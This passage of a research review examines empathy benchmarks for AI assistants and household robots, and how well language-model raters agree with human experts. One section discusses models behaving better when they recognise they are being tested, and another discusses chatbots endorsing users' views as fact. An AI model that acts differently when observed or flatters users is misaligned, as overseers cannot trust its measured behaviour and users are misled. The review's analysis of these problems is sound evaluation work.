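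The story therefore had to fit the film. The same film of someone sitting down can show a lawyer admiring a rare coin in one story and a doctor worrying about a difficult case in another. The benchmark has only 20 films, averaging 16 seconds each, so most of its variety is in the text.

A model then wrote two possible robot responses to each scenario. The robot can say anything, but it must either do nothing or choose from a list of 50 actions. Of these, 28 involve fetching an object and putting it on the bedroom or kitchen table. Others include switching on the radio, sitting on the bed and cooking a chicken. The list has no action for going over to a person, touching them or leaving them alone in a room. A robot limited to these actions could have left a mug of water in the bedroom for the woman on the stairs, but it could not have walked over to her.

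Finally, GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, picked the more empathic of the two responses. Before labelling the other scenarios, it saw five in which human annotators had made this choice and explained why. In all five, the preferred response has more actions and a longer speech than the rejected one. The annotators explained their choices by the characters' needs and never mentioned quantity. But a model that had learned only to prefer more actions and longer speech would have made the same five choices, and five examples are too few to distinguish that preference from a preference for empathy.

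### The librarian who doesn't call back

One of the five labelled examples is about a shy, introverted librarian who writes short stories. She has few friends, lives with her cat and moved to a new city to escape a toxic relationship. In the film, she runs to her phone, puts it on the nightstand, then runs to get an apple. She asks herself, "Should I call them now?" and tells herself to breathe. According to the scenario, a publisher interested in her stories has phoned, and she is too anxious to call back.

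A model tested on this sample would receive her background, the film and her remark, but not the explanation. It would then face three separate tasks:

- In scenario understanding, it describes what is going on.
- In empathetic planning, it says in up to 40 words what the robot should do.
- In empathetic actions, it lists commands from the permitted set and adds what the robot says.

The first task requires some guessing, because the model's input doesn't mention a publisher. The model could reasonably infer that the librarian is afraid of a call from someone in the relationship she left. That would explain her nerves just as well and fit all the evidence, but it would differ from the reference answer and call for a different response.

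In one candidate response, the robot brings an apple and suggests that a snack might help. In the other, it brings water and a book and tells the character, a shy librarian, that there is no rush to make a call that could get her stories published. The annotators preferred the second, because a shy person shouldn't feel pushed and a librarian would probably enjoy a book. But a friend might think she needed encouragement to call, so the answer labeled correct is only one reasonable opinion about what would help her.

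### Scoring against a reference answer

Chen and colleagues score the responses in two ways. The first compares them with a reference answer. For descriptions and plans, they use standard measures of shared wording and similar meaning. For actions, their main measure is overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{number of actions in both lists}}{\text{actions in the robot's list} + \text{actions in the reference list}}$$

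The preferred response to the librarian contains two actions, fetching water and fetching a book. A robot that brings coffee and a book has one action in common with it, so its overlap is $2 \times 1/(2 + 2) = 0.5$. A robot that only offers to practise the phone call with her gets 0. A robot that brings the water and the book but tells her to pull herself together gets 1, because the formula counts only actions.

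Chen and colleagues tested several models on 100 of the test samples. With the films as input, average overlap was 35% for GPT-4-vision, 32% for GPT-4-turbo, 28% for GPT-4o and 17% for LLaVA, an openly available model that handles images and text. There are many kind things to do for an anxious librarian and the reference contains only one combination of them, so these low figures don't show that most of the responses lacked empathy.

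Training on the benchmark raised overlap for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, from under 1% to 56% when it worked from written descriptions of the films, compared with 40% for GPT-4-turbo. Part of this improvement is real, since the untrained model usually did nothing and said little. But a model trained on thousands of preferred responses also learns which objects the benchmark's robots tend to fetch. Ten people who compared the trained model's responses with GPT-4-turbo's preferred the trained model overall. Their preference is better evidence of improvement than the overlap score, though they saw only ten pairs.

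### Scoring by rubric

In the second method, GPT-4-turbo gives each response a whole-number score up to 10 on each dimension, without a reference answer. Chen and colleagues compared a sample of these scores with human ratings and found an average ICC of about 0.75. The table shows the results they published in March 2025 for GPT-4o and LLaVA. As of late 2026, both models are several generations old.

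| Dimension | GPT-4o: understanding | GPT-4o: planning | GPT-4o: actions | LLaVA: understanding | LLaVA: planning | LLaVA: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action and dialogue association | 8.21 | 4.77 | 7.00 | 7.25 | 4.10 | 6.10 |
| Coherence | 8.57 | 5.51 | 7.41 | 7.96 | 4.58 | 7.09 |
| Emotional communication | 7.46 | 5.16 | 6.69 | 6.56 | 4.04 | 6.36 |
| Individual understanding | 6.91 | 4.63 | 5.69 | 6.64 | 3.92 | 5.39 |
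| Emotion regulation | – | 7.09 | 8.43 | – | 4.96 | 7.91 |
| Helpfulness | – | 5.76 | 8.08 | – | 4.95 | 7.35 |
| Adaptability | – | 4.50 | 6.19 | – | 3.49 | 5.31 |
| Legality | – | – | 9.97 | – | – | 9.46 |
| **Average** | 7.79 | 5.35 | 7.43 | 7.10 | 4.29 | 6.87 |

GPT-4o scored higher than LLaVA on every measure, but the comparison was uneven because GPT-4o received every fifth frame of each film, while LLaVA, which could not take several images at once, received only the middle frame. When legality is excluded, the average scores for actions fall to 7.07 for GPT-4o and 6.50 for LLaVA.

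Both models scored about two points lower for plans than for actions, although the actions are supposed to follow from a plan. This is probably because the planning instructions forbid writing out what the robot would say, and "Bring her a book" seems less empathetic without the kind words that go with it. If so, much of the score for "empathetic actions" comes from the speech.

The two scoring methods can also conflict. The rubric for adaptability gives fetching a glass of water and turning on the radio as examples of mechanical behaviour to avoid. Yet four of the five responses that the human annotators preferred involve water, the radio or both. A robot that copied these responses would match the references well but could lose points for adaptability.

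In both planning and acting, the scores for individual understanding and adaptability were among the lowest. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in newer models, testing 20 language models with simulated users based on 100 real-world profiles. The models were good at empathic responses in general but consistently failed to tailor their support to the individual.

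Household-robot benchmarks have since broadened. *LUDIUS* (2026) is about social intelligence in everyday interactions, and *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) is about robots that act on their own initiative and adapt to the user. Tests of emotional support have moved towards whole conversations.

### Following a whole conversation

The librarian can't reply that she doesn't want a book. In *EMPA*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the character can reply. They used a language model to extract the emotional needs from real conversations, then gave those needs to new characters. They wrote more than 1,000 scenarios and used 30 to compare models.

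One character, Lin Xiaoyue, is 23 and has left her job to study for a graduate entrance exam. She studies from six in the morning until eleven at night, but her practice scores are not improving. According to her profile, she wants someone to understand why she took the risk. She already has a study plan, so she needs little advice, and slogans about hard work irritate her.

Four agents take part in the test. A language model plays a character named Lin, and the model being tested tries to support her. A judge model scores each exchange and must quote evidence for its verdicts. A director model can bring up more of Lin's memories, change the pace or end the conversation.

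Before the conversation begins, the judge estimates how far the character is from having three needs met: being understood (cognitive), having her feelings accepted (affective) and finding the strength to act (proactive). These estimates form a vector $P$. After each exchange, the judge awards 1 or 3 points for progress on a dimension and deducts between 2 and 5 for harm. The resulting vector $v$ says what the reply achieved. The score for the exchange is the part of $v$ that points towards meeting the character's needs:

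$$\Delta E = v \cdot \frac{-P}{\lVert P \rVert}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lin starts at $P = (-6, -9, -18)$, so her greatest need is proactive. The length of $P$ is 21, and the ideal direction is $(2/7, 3/7, 6/7)$. One reply gives her a new understanding of why her scores have stalled, but lectures her. It earns 3 cognitive points, loses 2 proactive points and scores $3 \times 2/7 - 2 \times 6/7 = -0.86$. A simpler reply recognises that she is exhausted and says her decision was worth making. It earns 1 affective point and 1 proactive point and scores $3/7 + 6/7 = 1.29$. The first reply scores lower because it addresses her cognitive need, which is her smallest, and loses points on her proactive need.

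The final score combines the outcome of the conversation (40%), efficiency (20%) and stability (40%). The table gives results for 6 of the 16 models on the leaderboard.

| Model | Outcome | Efficiency | Stability | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 113 | 121 | 94 | 107.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 104 | 104 | 94 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 102 | 97 | 93 | 97.6 |
| Seed 2.0 | 104 | 60 | 85 | 87.6 |
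| GPT-4o | 31 | 23 | 41 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | 21 | 14.3 |

Seed 2.0 achieved the same outcomes as Gemini 3 Pro but much less efficiently. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to caution, saying that cautious models keep validating the user's feelings and are slow to help the user move on. Half of the 30 characters have a high threshold for accepting empathy and reject stock phrases, and these characters were harder for all the models.

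Some of the scores can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than GPT-4o on efficiency even though it left users worse off. One component of efficiency measures how directly the user's state moved from start to finish, so a conversation in which the user steadily gets worse can score high on that component.

The test may also be nearly too easy for the best models. Another component divides the average score per turn by a "theoretical maximum" of 3.46, and Claude 4.6 Opus reached 139% of it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that maximum as if a reply could earn at most 2 points on each dimension, but the judge can award 3, so the real maximum is 5.20. Claude averaged about 4.8, which means the judge must have given it top marks for almost everything. That leaves little room to measure progress in later models.

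### Does EMPA's score follow the character's needs?

Zhang and colleagues checked this by changing one thing at a time. In the first experiment, they took 251 replies that suited a character and reversed some of the character's priorities without changing the replies. For example, a reply that suited a character who wanted analysis was now scored for a character who disliked analysis. If the score depends on the character's needs, it should fall. It fell in 72.5% of cases, by an average of 1.22 from a starting average of 2.61. But the median fall was only 0.17, so in at least half the cases the score barely fell or did not fall at all.

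In the second experiment, they replaced 98 replies with gushing sympathy, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. Scores fell in 81.6% of cases, by 4.36 on average. When they measured only the strength of a reply, not its direction, the replacements scored higher than the originals, which is good evidence for taking direction into account.

These experiments show that the score responds to what is written in the profile, but not that a person like Lin would feel helped. Zhang and colleagues tried to test this by asking people to study a profile and rate the replies as if they were that character. The raters disagreed substantially, especially when they had to imagine lives far from their own, such as that of an elite climber or someone with a rare disease. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the ratings were too unstable to validate small differences in the score, and published no agreement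 figures. They may well be right about the ratings, but EMPA still has no human standard to compare its judge against.

### Characters in crisis

Invented characters are especially useful where a bad response could endanger a real person. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. For each conversation, a model drafted a checklist and a clinician revised it. The most important items carry more weight. Three language models judge which items the final reply satisfies.

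The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted items, and the median model met 71.4%. The median model met 85% of the items for compassion but only 46% of those for de-escalation, which means calming the situation without endorsing harm. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards practical help that the clinician had specified. Most of these failures were partial, since the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of a sample of 200 conversations.

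A model may score low even if it is able to do better. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own failed replies next to a reply that satisfied the missing item. For 85% of the lost weight, the model could tell which reply satisfied the item when shown the item's wording, but did not judge that reply the better message to send. The models seem to judge good support differently from the clinicians.

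The user's messages in DistressBench are fixed in advance, so the second message is the same even if the model's first reply would have calmed the user. This makes the comparison between models fair, but Rein and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can't test how a model adapts when a user escalates.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, used a language model to play users who become more hostile and try to justify bad behaviour. The simulated user reads the agent's replies, but the stage of the conversation determines its general approach. It starts hesitant, is blaming others by the middle, then challenges the agent directly and finishes by wearily restating its position. This is a good test of whether an agent stays patient but a poor test of whether it can calm someone down, because the user's mood follows a schedule however good the replies are.

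GPT-4o scored 7.4 out of 10 for empathy in Deng and colleagues' study and also averaged 7.4 for its actions in EmpathyAgent. It came twelfth out of 16 in EMPA. The scales are not comparable, but GPT-4o's standing probably differs largely because EMPA's judge penalises formulaic sympathy and half of EMPA's characters reject it.

Scoring every turn can be unreliable. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label safety problems turn by turn, the clinicians' agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of about 0.03. Their kappa was 0.64 on checklist items about the final reply in the same conversations. The labels concerned safety rather than empathy, but EMPA also builds its scores from verdicts on individual exchanges. It is hard to say what a correct verdict on each exchange would be if trained clinicians can't agree on where a conversation goes wrong.

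### What invented characters make possible

The main advantage of written scenarios and characters is that researchers can control the test. Every model talks to the same librarian, so one model can't score higher because it had an easier user. Researchers can also repeat the test, as Rein and colleagues did by running every model three times. And they can change a single fact about a character while keeping everything else the same, which they couldn't do with a real person. Zhang and colleagues did this when they reversed their characters' priorities.

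An invented character also has a known background. An observer who reads a real conversation has to guess whether the user wanted advice. Lin's profile provides that information, so it is possible to score whether support suits her as an individual. But the profile also limits what she can need. A real student might insist that she has a study plan and realise, halfway through a conversation, that the plan is the problem. An agent that helped her see this would deserve credit, but EMPA instructs its judge to base its verdicts on the profile.

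The character also has nothing at stake. The librarian won't lose a publishing deal if the robot encourages her to keep putting off the call. Her scenario ends before anyone could find out whether the water and the book helped her.

### When simulated users react differently from real ones

A character played by a language model can react, but it may not react as a real person would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than the real participants. The tasks were practical and did not involve emotional support, but *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) describes the same fault in simulated help-seekers, who rarely resist advice or hold back information. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026),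 cites work by Naous and colleagues in which assistants scored substantially lower with more realistic simulated users.

Making the characters more difficult does not necessarily make them more realistic. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated and real users' responses in real conversations where an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It objected mainly when the assistant was factually wrong, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Two Claude models responded to being challenged much as real users did, but they pushed back far too often overall.

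A simulator can therefore argue about as much as a real person but for different reasons. Huang's conversations were not about emotional support, so the result may not carry over directly. If it does, a simulated Lin might object when a reply gets a fact about the exam wrong but not when one belittles her ambition. The test would then count accurate replies as empathetic. Huang recommends checking each simulator separately, since they differ so much.

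*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) splits posts by real people into pieces and sends them to a model one at a time, as if the writer were gradually telling the story. The problems and the language are real, but the posts were written beforehand, so their writers can't react to the model's replies.

The choice of scenes also matters. *EIBench* (2026) goes beyond emotional support to test whether a model can handle pressure, recover from its own mistakes and build rapport with someone who isn't upset. Recovering from mistakes is particularly relevant to household robots, which will eventually misjudge someone's mood.

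### Telling the model to be empathic

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested than it would in ordinary use. In EmpathyAgent, the model hardly has to infer that the test is about empathy, because it is instructed to assume that it is an empathic robot and to work out the person's emotional state. Deng and colleagues also instructed all but one of their models to be emotionally sensitive. These scores measure what a model can do when asked for empathy, and are weaker evidence of what it will do when its instructions are about housework and the person it works for comes home upset.

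Rein and colleagues gave their models only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, which is closer to normal use. A model might still notice that a scenario looks artificial. EmpathyAgent's characters, for instance, come with a neat list of personality traits that no real user would supply. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether such clues change a model's behaviour. Researchers could test this simply by giving a robot a list of chores, leaving out the profile and any mention of empathy, and having the librarian walk past talking to herself. If the robot carried on with the chores, its score in the original test would be a poor guide to how it would behave in her home.

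## Do model raters agree with human raters?

Language models did most of the scoring in EmpathyAgent, EMPA and DistressBench, so the reliability of those results depends on how well the models judge empathy. Researchers can check this by having people score some of the same responses. The checks published so far show good agreement on some aspects of empathy and almost none on others.

### Twenty-one questions about 200 conversations

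Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts, crowd workers and language models on 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, and each dataset has its own scoring scheme:

- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, about whether the helper understood the person's feelings, stayed on topic and wrote clearly.
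- EPITOME has its usual three dimensions.
- Perceived Empathy has nine questions, most of them about how a reply would make the other person feel.
- Lend an Ear has six questions. The same group later used this scheme to score volunteers who were comforting a language model.

Three communication specialists who co-authored the study each gave 1,050 scores. The crowd scores came from workers recruited online. EPITOME had one worker per conversation, while the other datasets usually had several, whose scores the researchers averaged. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored the conversations, and the main analysis uses Gemini's scores.

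The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and only 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper's discussion section gives 0.20 for the crowd, but 0.33 is the median of the figures in its results.) Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) have since published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, again concluding that models approach the experts' reliability and exceed the crowd's.

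The table gives the results for all 21 questions. The column for experts shows the middle value of the three possible pairs.

| Scheme and question | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Empathetic Dialogues** | | | |
| Empathy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| **EPITOME** | | | |
| Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
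| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| **Perceived Empathy** | | | |
| Understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Validated | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Affirmed | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Accepted | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Seen | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Emotional support | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
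| Motivation (effort put into the reply) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| **Lend an Ear** | | | |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Advice giving | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Self-oriented | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd did on 18 of the 21 questions. It did best on acts that are easy to see in the text. Its agreement with the experts was 0.86 on encouraging elaboration, which a rater can score mainly by noticing whether the helper asked questions. The experts also agreed with each other more on questions and advice than on understanding, which a rater has to infer.

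Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 questions. In one EPITOME conversation, the helper asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts called this a weak exploration because it left the support to somebody else. The crowd worker gave it the top score. Kumar and colleagues suspect that untrained raters give helpers credit for meaning well.

### The dismissive reply

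Gemini's agreement with the experts was lowest, at 0.17, on whether the helper dismissed the other person's emotions. Dismissing emotions is one of the most important failures for an empathy test to detect. In supplementary tests, Kumar and colleagues used two kinds of prompt with all three models, and agreement on dismissal ranged from 0.05 to 0.14.

Dismissive replies may be uncommon, and kappa tends to be low when one score dominates. This could explain the low agreement only in part, because the experts reached 0.49 on the same conversations. The models also agreed with one another far more than with the experts. Krippendorff's alpha among the three models was at least 0.51 on every question, so they seem to have scored dismissal similarly to one another and differently from the experts. Averaging their scores would not have removed that difference.

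One of the helpers in the study wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. Four crowd workers described it in four different ways, as validating, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding and dismissive. The wording isn't hostile, so a rater has to consider its effect on the conversation. A household robot could make the same mistake by telling the woman on the stairs that lots of people go through this with their parents.

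The failure also affects the group's later study of volunteers, which used model raters and subtracted a score for dismissing emotions when calculating the total. That score has the weakest support of any part of the total, while the scores for encouraging elaboration have much better support.

### Did Gemini really match the experts?

The medians of 0.60 and 0.58 are not directly comparable, because Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' scores but compared each expert with one other expert. The median of several scores is easier to agree with because it removes some of the quirks of individual raters. This helps explain why Gemini reached 0.59 for interpretations when the experts reached only 0.29 with each other. A fairer test would compare Gemini and one expert with the same reference, such as the average of the other two experts' scores.

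Gemini also had more help than the crowd. Its prompt included three examples with expert scores and a long guide to supportive conversation, which favored open questions and validation and cautioned against unsolicited advice. So the study shows that a model can apply one school of thought about good support when given instructions and examples. Experts who think a distressed person often needs a plan might have agreed with Gemini less.

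The comparison may be unfair to the experts too. Communication researchers usually train raters together until they agree well enough, but these experts had only a short briefing. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard the experts' agreement as a lower bound.

The agreement figures for individual questions are not very stable. For advice giving, Gemini's agreement with the experts is 0.66 in the main results but 0.47 in the supplementary ones, although both used a prompt with scored examples. A different run or version of the model may explain the gap. A difference of 0.1 between two model raters is therefore weak evidence that one agrees more closely with the experts.

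### Why not simply count correct answers?

Many studies of model raters treat the human score as the correct answer and report how often the model finds it. A common measure is F1. For a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a reply is dismissive, it combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the true cases that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

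Kumar and colleagues argue that F1 is misleading for ratings of empathy. It counts a rating of 6 instead of 7 as a complete miss, so scales with more points produce lower scores. The experts averaged an F1 of 63.9 (out of 100) on EPITOME's three-point scale and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale. Yet their average weighted kappa was lower on EPITOME (0.46) than on Perceived Empathy (0.60).

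Researchers can turn a scale into a yes-or-no judgement by splitting it into high and low scores, but the result then depends on where they split it. In one comparison with crowd ratings of whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 was 16.4 on the full scale and anywhere from 45 to 94.7 after a split. Calculating F1 also requires a correct answer, and there may not be one when experts disagree.

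In *Scoring with Large Language Models*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked four OpenAI models to rate replies as bad, okay or good, and compared the answers with existing human ratings. GPT-4o-mini did best, matching the human rating 46.6% of the time, while GPT-4o matched it 38.8% of the time. Random guessing would score 33.3%, because the researchers used equal numbers of replies with each human rating. Further training on the human ratings raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 54.7%.

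Before balancing, 59% of the replies had a "good" rating, so a rater that always answered "good" would have scored 59% on that original set, higher than the trained model's 54.7%. Xie and colleagues don't report how often two people gave the same rating. The model's 54.7% would be poor if people agreed with each other 90% of the time, but close to the best possible if they agreed 55% of the time.

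Kumar and colleagues are right that F1 is a bad way to compare raters across different scales, but recall is useful when the aim is to catch something harmful. A developer would want to know how many dismissive replies Gemini missed and how many harmless ones it flagged, and the kappa of 0.17 for dismissal gives neither number.

### Nine questions that are nearly one

The 21 questions are not 21 independent tests. Kumar and colleagues measured their overlap with the variance inflation factor, which shows how well the answers to the other questions in a scheme predict the answers to one of them:

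$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in one question's scores that the other questions predict, so a variance inflation factor of 10 means that they predict 90% of it. For the experts' scores, the factor exceeded 10 on all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues and on eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. An expert who judged that a reply would make a person feel seen nearly always judged that it would also make them feel understood.

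Nine of the 21 kappas behind the median of 0.60 come from Perceived Empathy and measure agreement on nearly the same judgement, so that judgement heavily influences the median. Lend an Ear better shows how agreement varies, because its six questions concern different behaviours. Gemini's agreement with the experts on these questions ranges from 0.17 to 0.86.

### EmpathyAgent's single figure

To check GPT-4-turbo's scores in EmpathyAgent, Chen and colleagues sampled 50 data points and asked people to rate the responses with the same instructions. The check covered all three tasks and every dimension except legality. The average ICC was 74.76%, which they took to confirm high reliability. Under Koo and Li's guidelines, it is at the top of the "moderate" range.

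The average ICC of 0.75 covers seven dimensions, and no separate figure was published for any of them. All seven could have an ICC of 0.75, or six could have 0.85 and one 0.15. If that one were adaptability, the finding that models are particularly weak at adaptability would have almost no support. Such a spread is plausible, since Gemini's average kappa in Kumar's study was 0.57 but its kappa for dismissal was 0.17.

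Chen and colleagues also mention a 95% confidence interval without giving its limits. For a single ICC of 0.75, based on 50 responses scored by both one person and one model, a standard approximation gives an interval from about 0.60 to 0.85. They also do not state which form of the ICC they used. If it measures consistency, it does not show whether GPT-4-turbo's average scores match the human averages.

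EmpathyAgent took the practice of scoring with GPT from SOTOPIA, a 2023 test of social intelligence in which language agents play invented characters. Evidence from SOTOPIA could not fill these gaps, because EmpathyAgent uses different dimensions and its robots respond with physical actions.

Studies can report agreement for each dimension even when the results are uneven. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a study of safety ratings, reports an overall agreement of 0.81 between GPT-4o and a consensus of clinicians, as well as agreement for each dimension. The figures for individual dimensions varied and were less certain, because most conversations received similar ratings within a dimension.

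### Ranking chatbots and judging replies

In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger check. They took 1,000 messages from counselling datasets and collected ten replies to each, one from a person and nine from language models. Three people with psychiatric training and four language models rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

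The table shows how closely each model rater agreed with the human experts on empathy. Bias is how much higher the model's average score was than the experts'.

| Model rater | ICC, consistency (95% interval) | ICC, absolute agreement | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 (0.43–0.96) | 0.47 | +0.64 |
| o4-mini | 0.88 (0.48–0.95) | 0.50 | +0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 (0.40–0.92) | 0.38 | +0.70 |
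| GPT-4o | 0.84 (0.33–0.89) | 0.29 | +0.82 |

All four models ranked the chatbots much as the experts did, but gave them considerably higher scores. The intervals are wide because Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over the 1,000 messages before calculating the ICCs, so each ICC compares only nine averages.

Averaging also hides disagreement about individual replies. A model rater could give high scores to a chatbot's cold replies and low scores to its kind ones, and still match the human raters' average for that chatbot. Badawi and colleagues' figures for squared error suggest that individual scores differed considerably. For Claude, the mean squared error on empathy was 1.18. Claude's bias towards higher scores accounts for $0.64^2 = 0.41$ of that, which leaves 0.77, and the square root of 0.77 is 0.88. So even after correcting for this bias, Claude's scores for single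 replies typically differed from the experts' by almost a point on a five-point scale. The results for the other three models are nearly the same.

These model raters are therefore better suited to comparing the average empathy of two chatbots than to judging whether a particular reply was good enough. Judging individual replies matters more for a robot that checks its own reply before speaking.

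Training a model to rate may make its scores less overgenerous. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) describes TheraJudge, a model trained to rate. Its ICC with experts for empathy was 0.93 for consistency and 0.92 for absolute agreement, so it closely matched how high the experts' scores were as well as their ranking. The comparison figures for models not trained to rate are the same as Badawi and colleagues', which suggests that the study used the same data and probably the same averaging. If so, the result supports using TheraJudge to rank chatbots but doesn't show how well it scores single replies.

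### What therapists do, one turn at a time

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) had models score individual turns in transcripts of real therapy. They used EPITOME's three dimensions and added reflection, in which the therapist restates or builds on what the client has said. GPT-4o-mini was their main model, and they averaged three runs to reduce random variation. The human raters were trained university students.

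In the preprint *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), agreement between the model and the students, measured by ICC on 50 turns per dimension, was 0.75 for interpretation, 0.73 for exploration, 0.66 for reflection and 0.60 for emotional reactions. The students also agreed with each other least on reflection and emotional reactions. According to the preprint, measures used for clinical decisions conventionally need an ICC above 0.75, and not all of these reach it.

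These results only partly match those of Kumar and colleagues. Agreement on exploration was good in both studies, which makes sense because questions are easy to spot. Interpretation was the easiest dimension for the model in the therapy transcripts, but it was among the hardest for the experts in Kumar's study. This may be because a therapist's interpretation is often a deliberate statement about the client, while a stranger on Reddit may only hint at understanding. Agreement therefore depends on the kind of conversation as well as the dimension's definition.

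Doctors and a model agreed more closely in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to questions about eye care. Kappa for empathy was 0.79 between the model and a senior ophthalmologist, 0.74 between the model and a junior doctor, and 0.65 between the two doctors. Weighting barely changed these figures, as would happen if the raters mostly used only two scores. If so, agreement may have been higher because telling an empathic answer from a plainly unempathic one is easier than placing it on a seven-point scale.

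### When comfort comes with agreement

None of the 21 questions in Kumar's study penalises a helper for being too supportive. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, who co-wrote the study, warns about chatbots that treat feelings as facts or assure people they did nothing wrong. Suppose the woman on the stairs says that the nurses must have upset her father. Replying that the nurses obviously upset him may feel as warm as saying that the visit sounds painful, but it presents a guess as a fact.

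In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters notice the difference. They divided supportive behaviour into soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's view of what happened or who was to blame). Raters first decided whether a behaviour was present, then scored its strength from 1 to 4. Separating these steps shows whether a rater missed a behaviour or only judged its strength differently.

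Two people trained in counselling scored 60 replies that a GPT-5.6 model wrote to Reddit posts. Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Sonnet 5 and members of the public scored the same replies. The table gives weighted kappas.

| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Expert average and Qwen3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Expert average and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
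| Expert average and public average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Both models agreed fairly well with the experts on all three behaviours. On endorsing, they agreed with the experts' average more than the experts agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outperformed the experts, because an average varies less than one person's score. The experts' kappa of 0.40 is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

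Members of the public often failed to notice endorsement. When both experts found a form of it in a reply, a majority of public raters found it only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for soothing. Individual public raters were also rarely consistent, with an ICC of 0.08 for endorsement.

Chi and colleagues chose replies to cover a wide range of endorsement. This was sensible because endorsement is uncommon, but a wider range tends to raise kappa. The models might agree less with experts on an ordinary sample, where most replies contain little endorsement.

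### Does a better rubric help?

Some disagreement comes from vague instructions. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model raters in healthcare, describes a study by Li and colleagues of 859 text counselling sessions. Four models rated the relationship between counsellor and client, including whether the two seemed to like each other. Detailed guidelines with examples of behaviour raised the average correlation with human experts by about 24%, and raised it by 76% for GPT-4's ratings of liking. GPT-4's best overall correlation was still only about 0.50.

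By contrast, Chen, Jin and colleagues found that simplifying a definition reduced noise more than elaborating it did. The two findings are compatible if raters benefit from knowing which behaviour to look for and longer definitions often don't specify it. Chen, Jin and colleagues also found that scores became more consistent when the model had to cite specific cues from the conversation.

Asking a model to reason before scoring is a less reliable remedy. In Kumar and colleagues' supplementary tests, it raised Claude's agreement with the experts on interpretations from 0.52 to 0.64 but lowered GPT-4o's agreement on encouraging elaboration from 0.70 to 0.49. It did not solve the problem of dismissal for any of the three models.

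### Regulation, adaptability and coherence

Most of these studies measure warmth, understanding or questions. Evidence about three of EmpathyAgent's other dimensions is much thinner.

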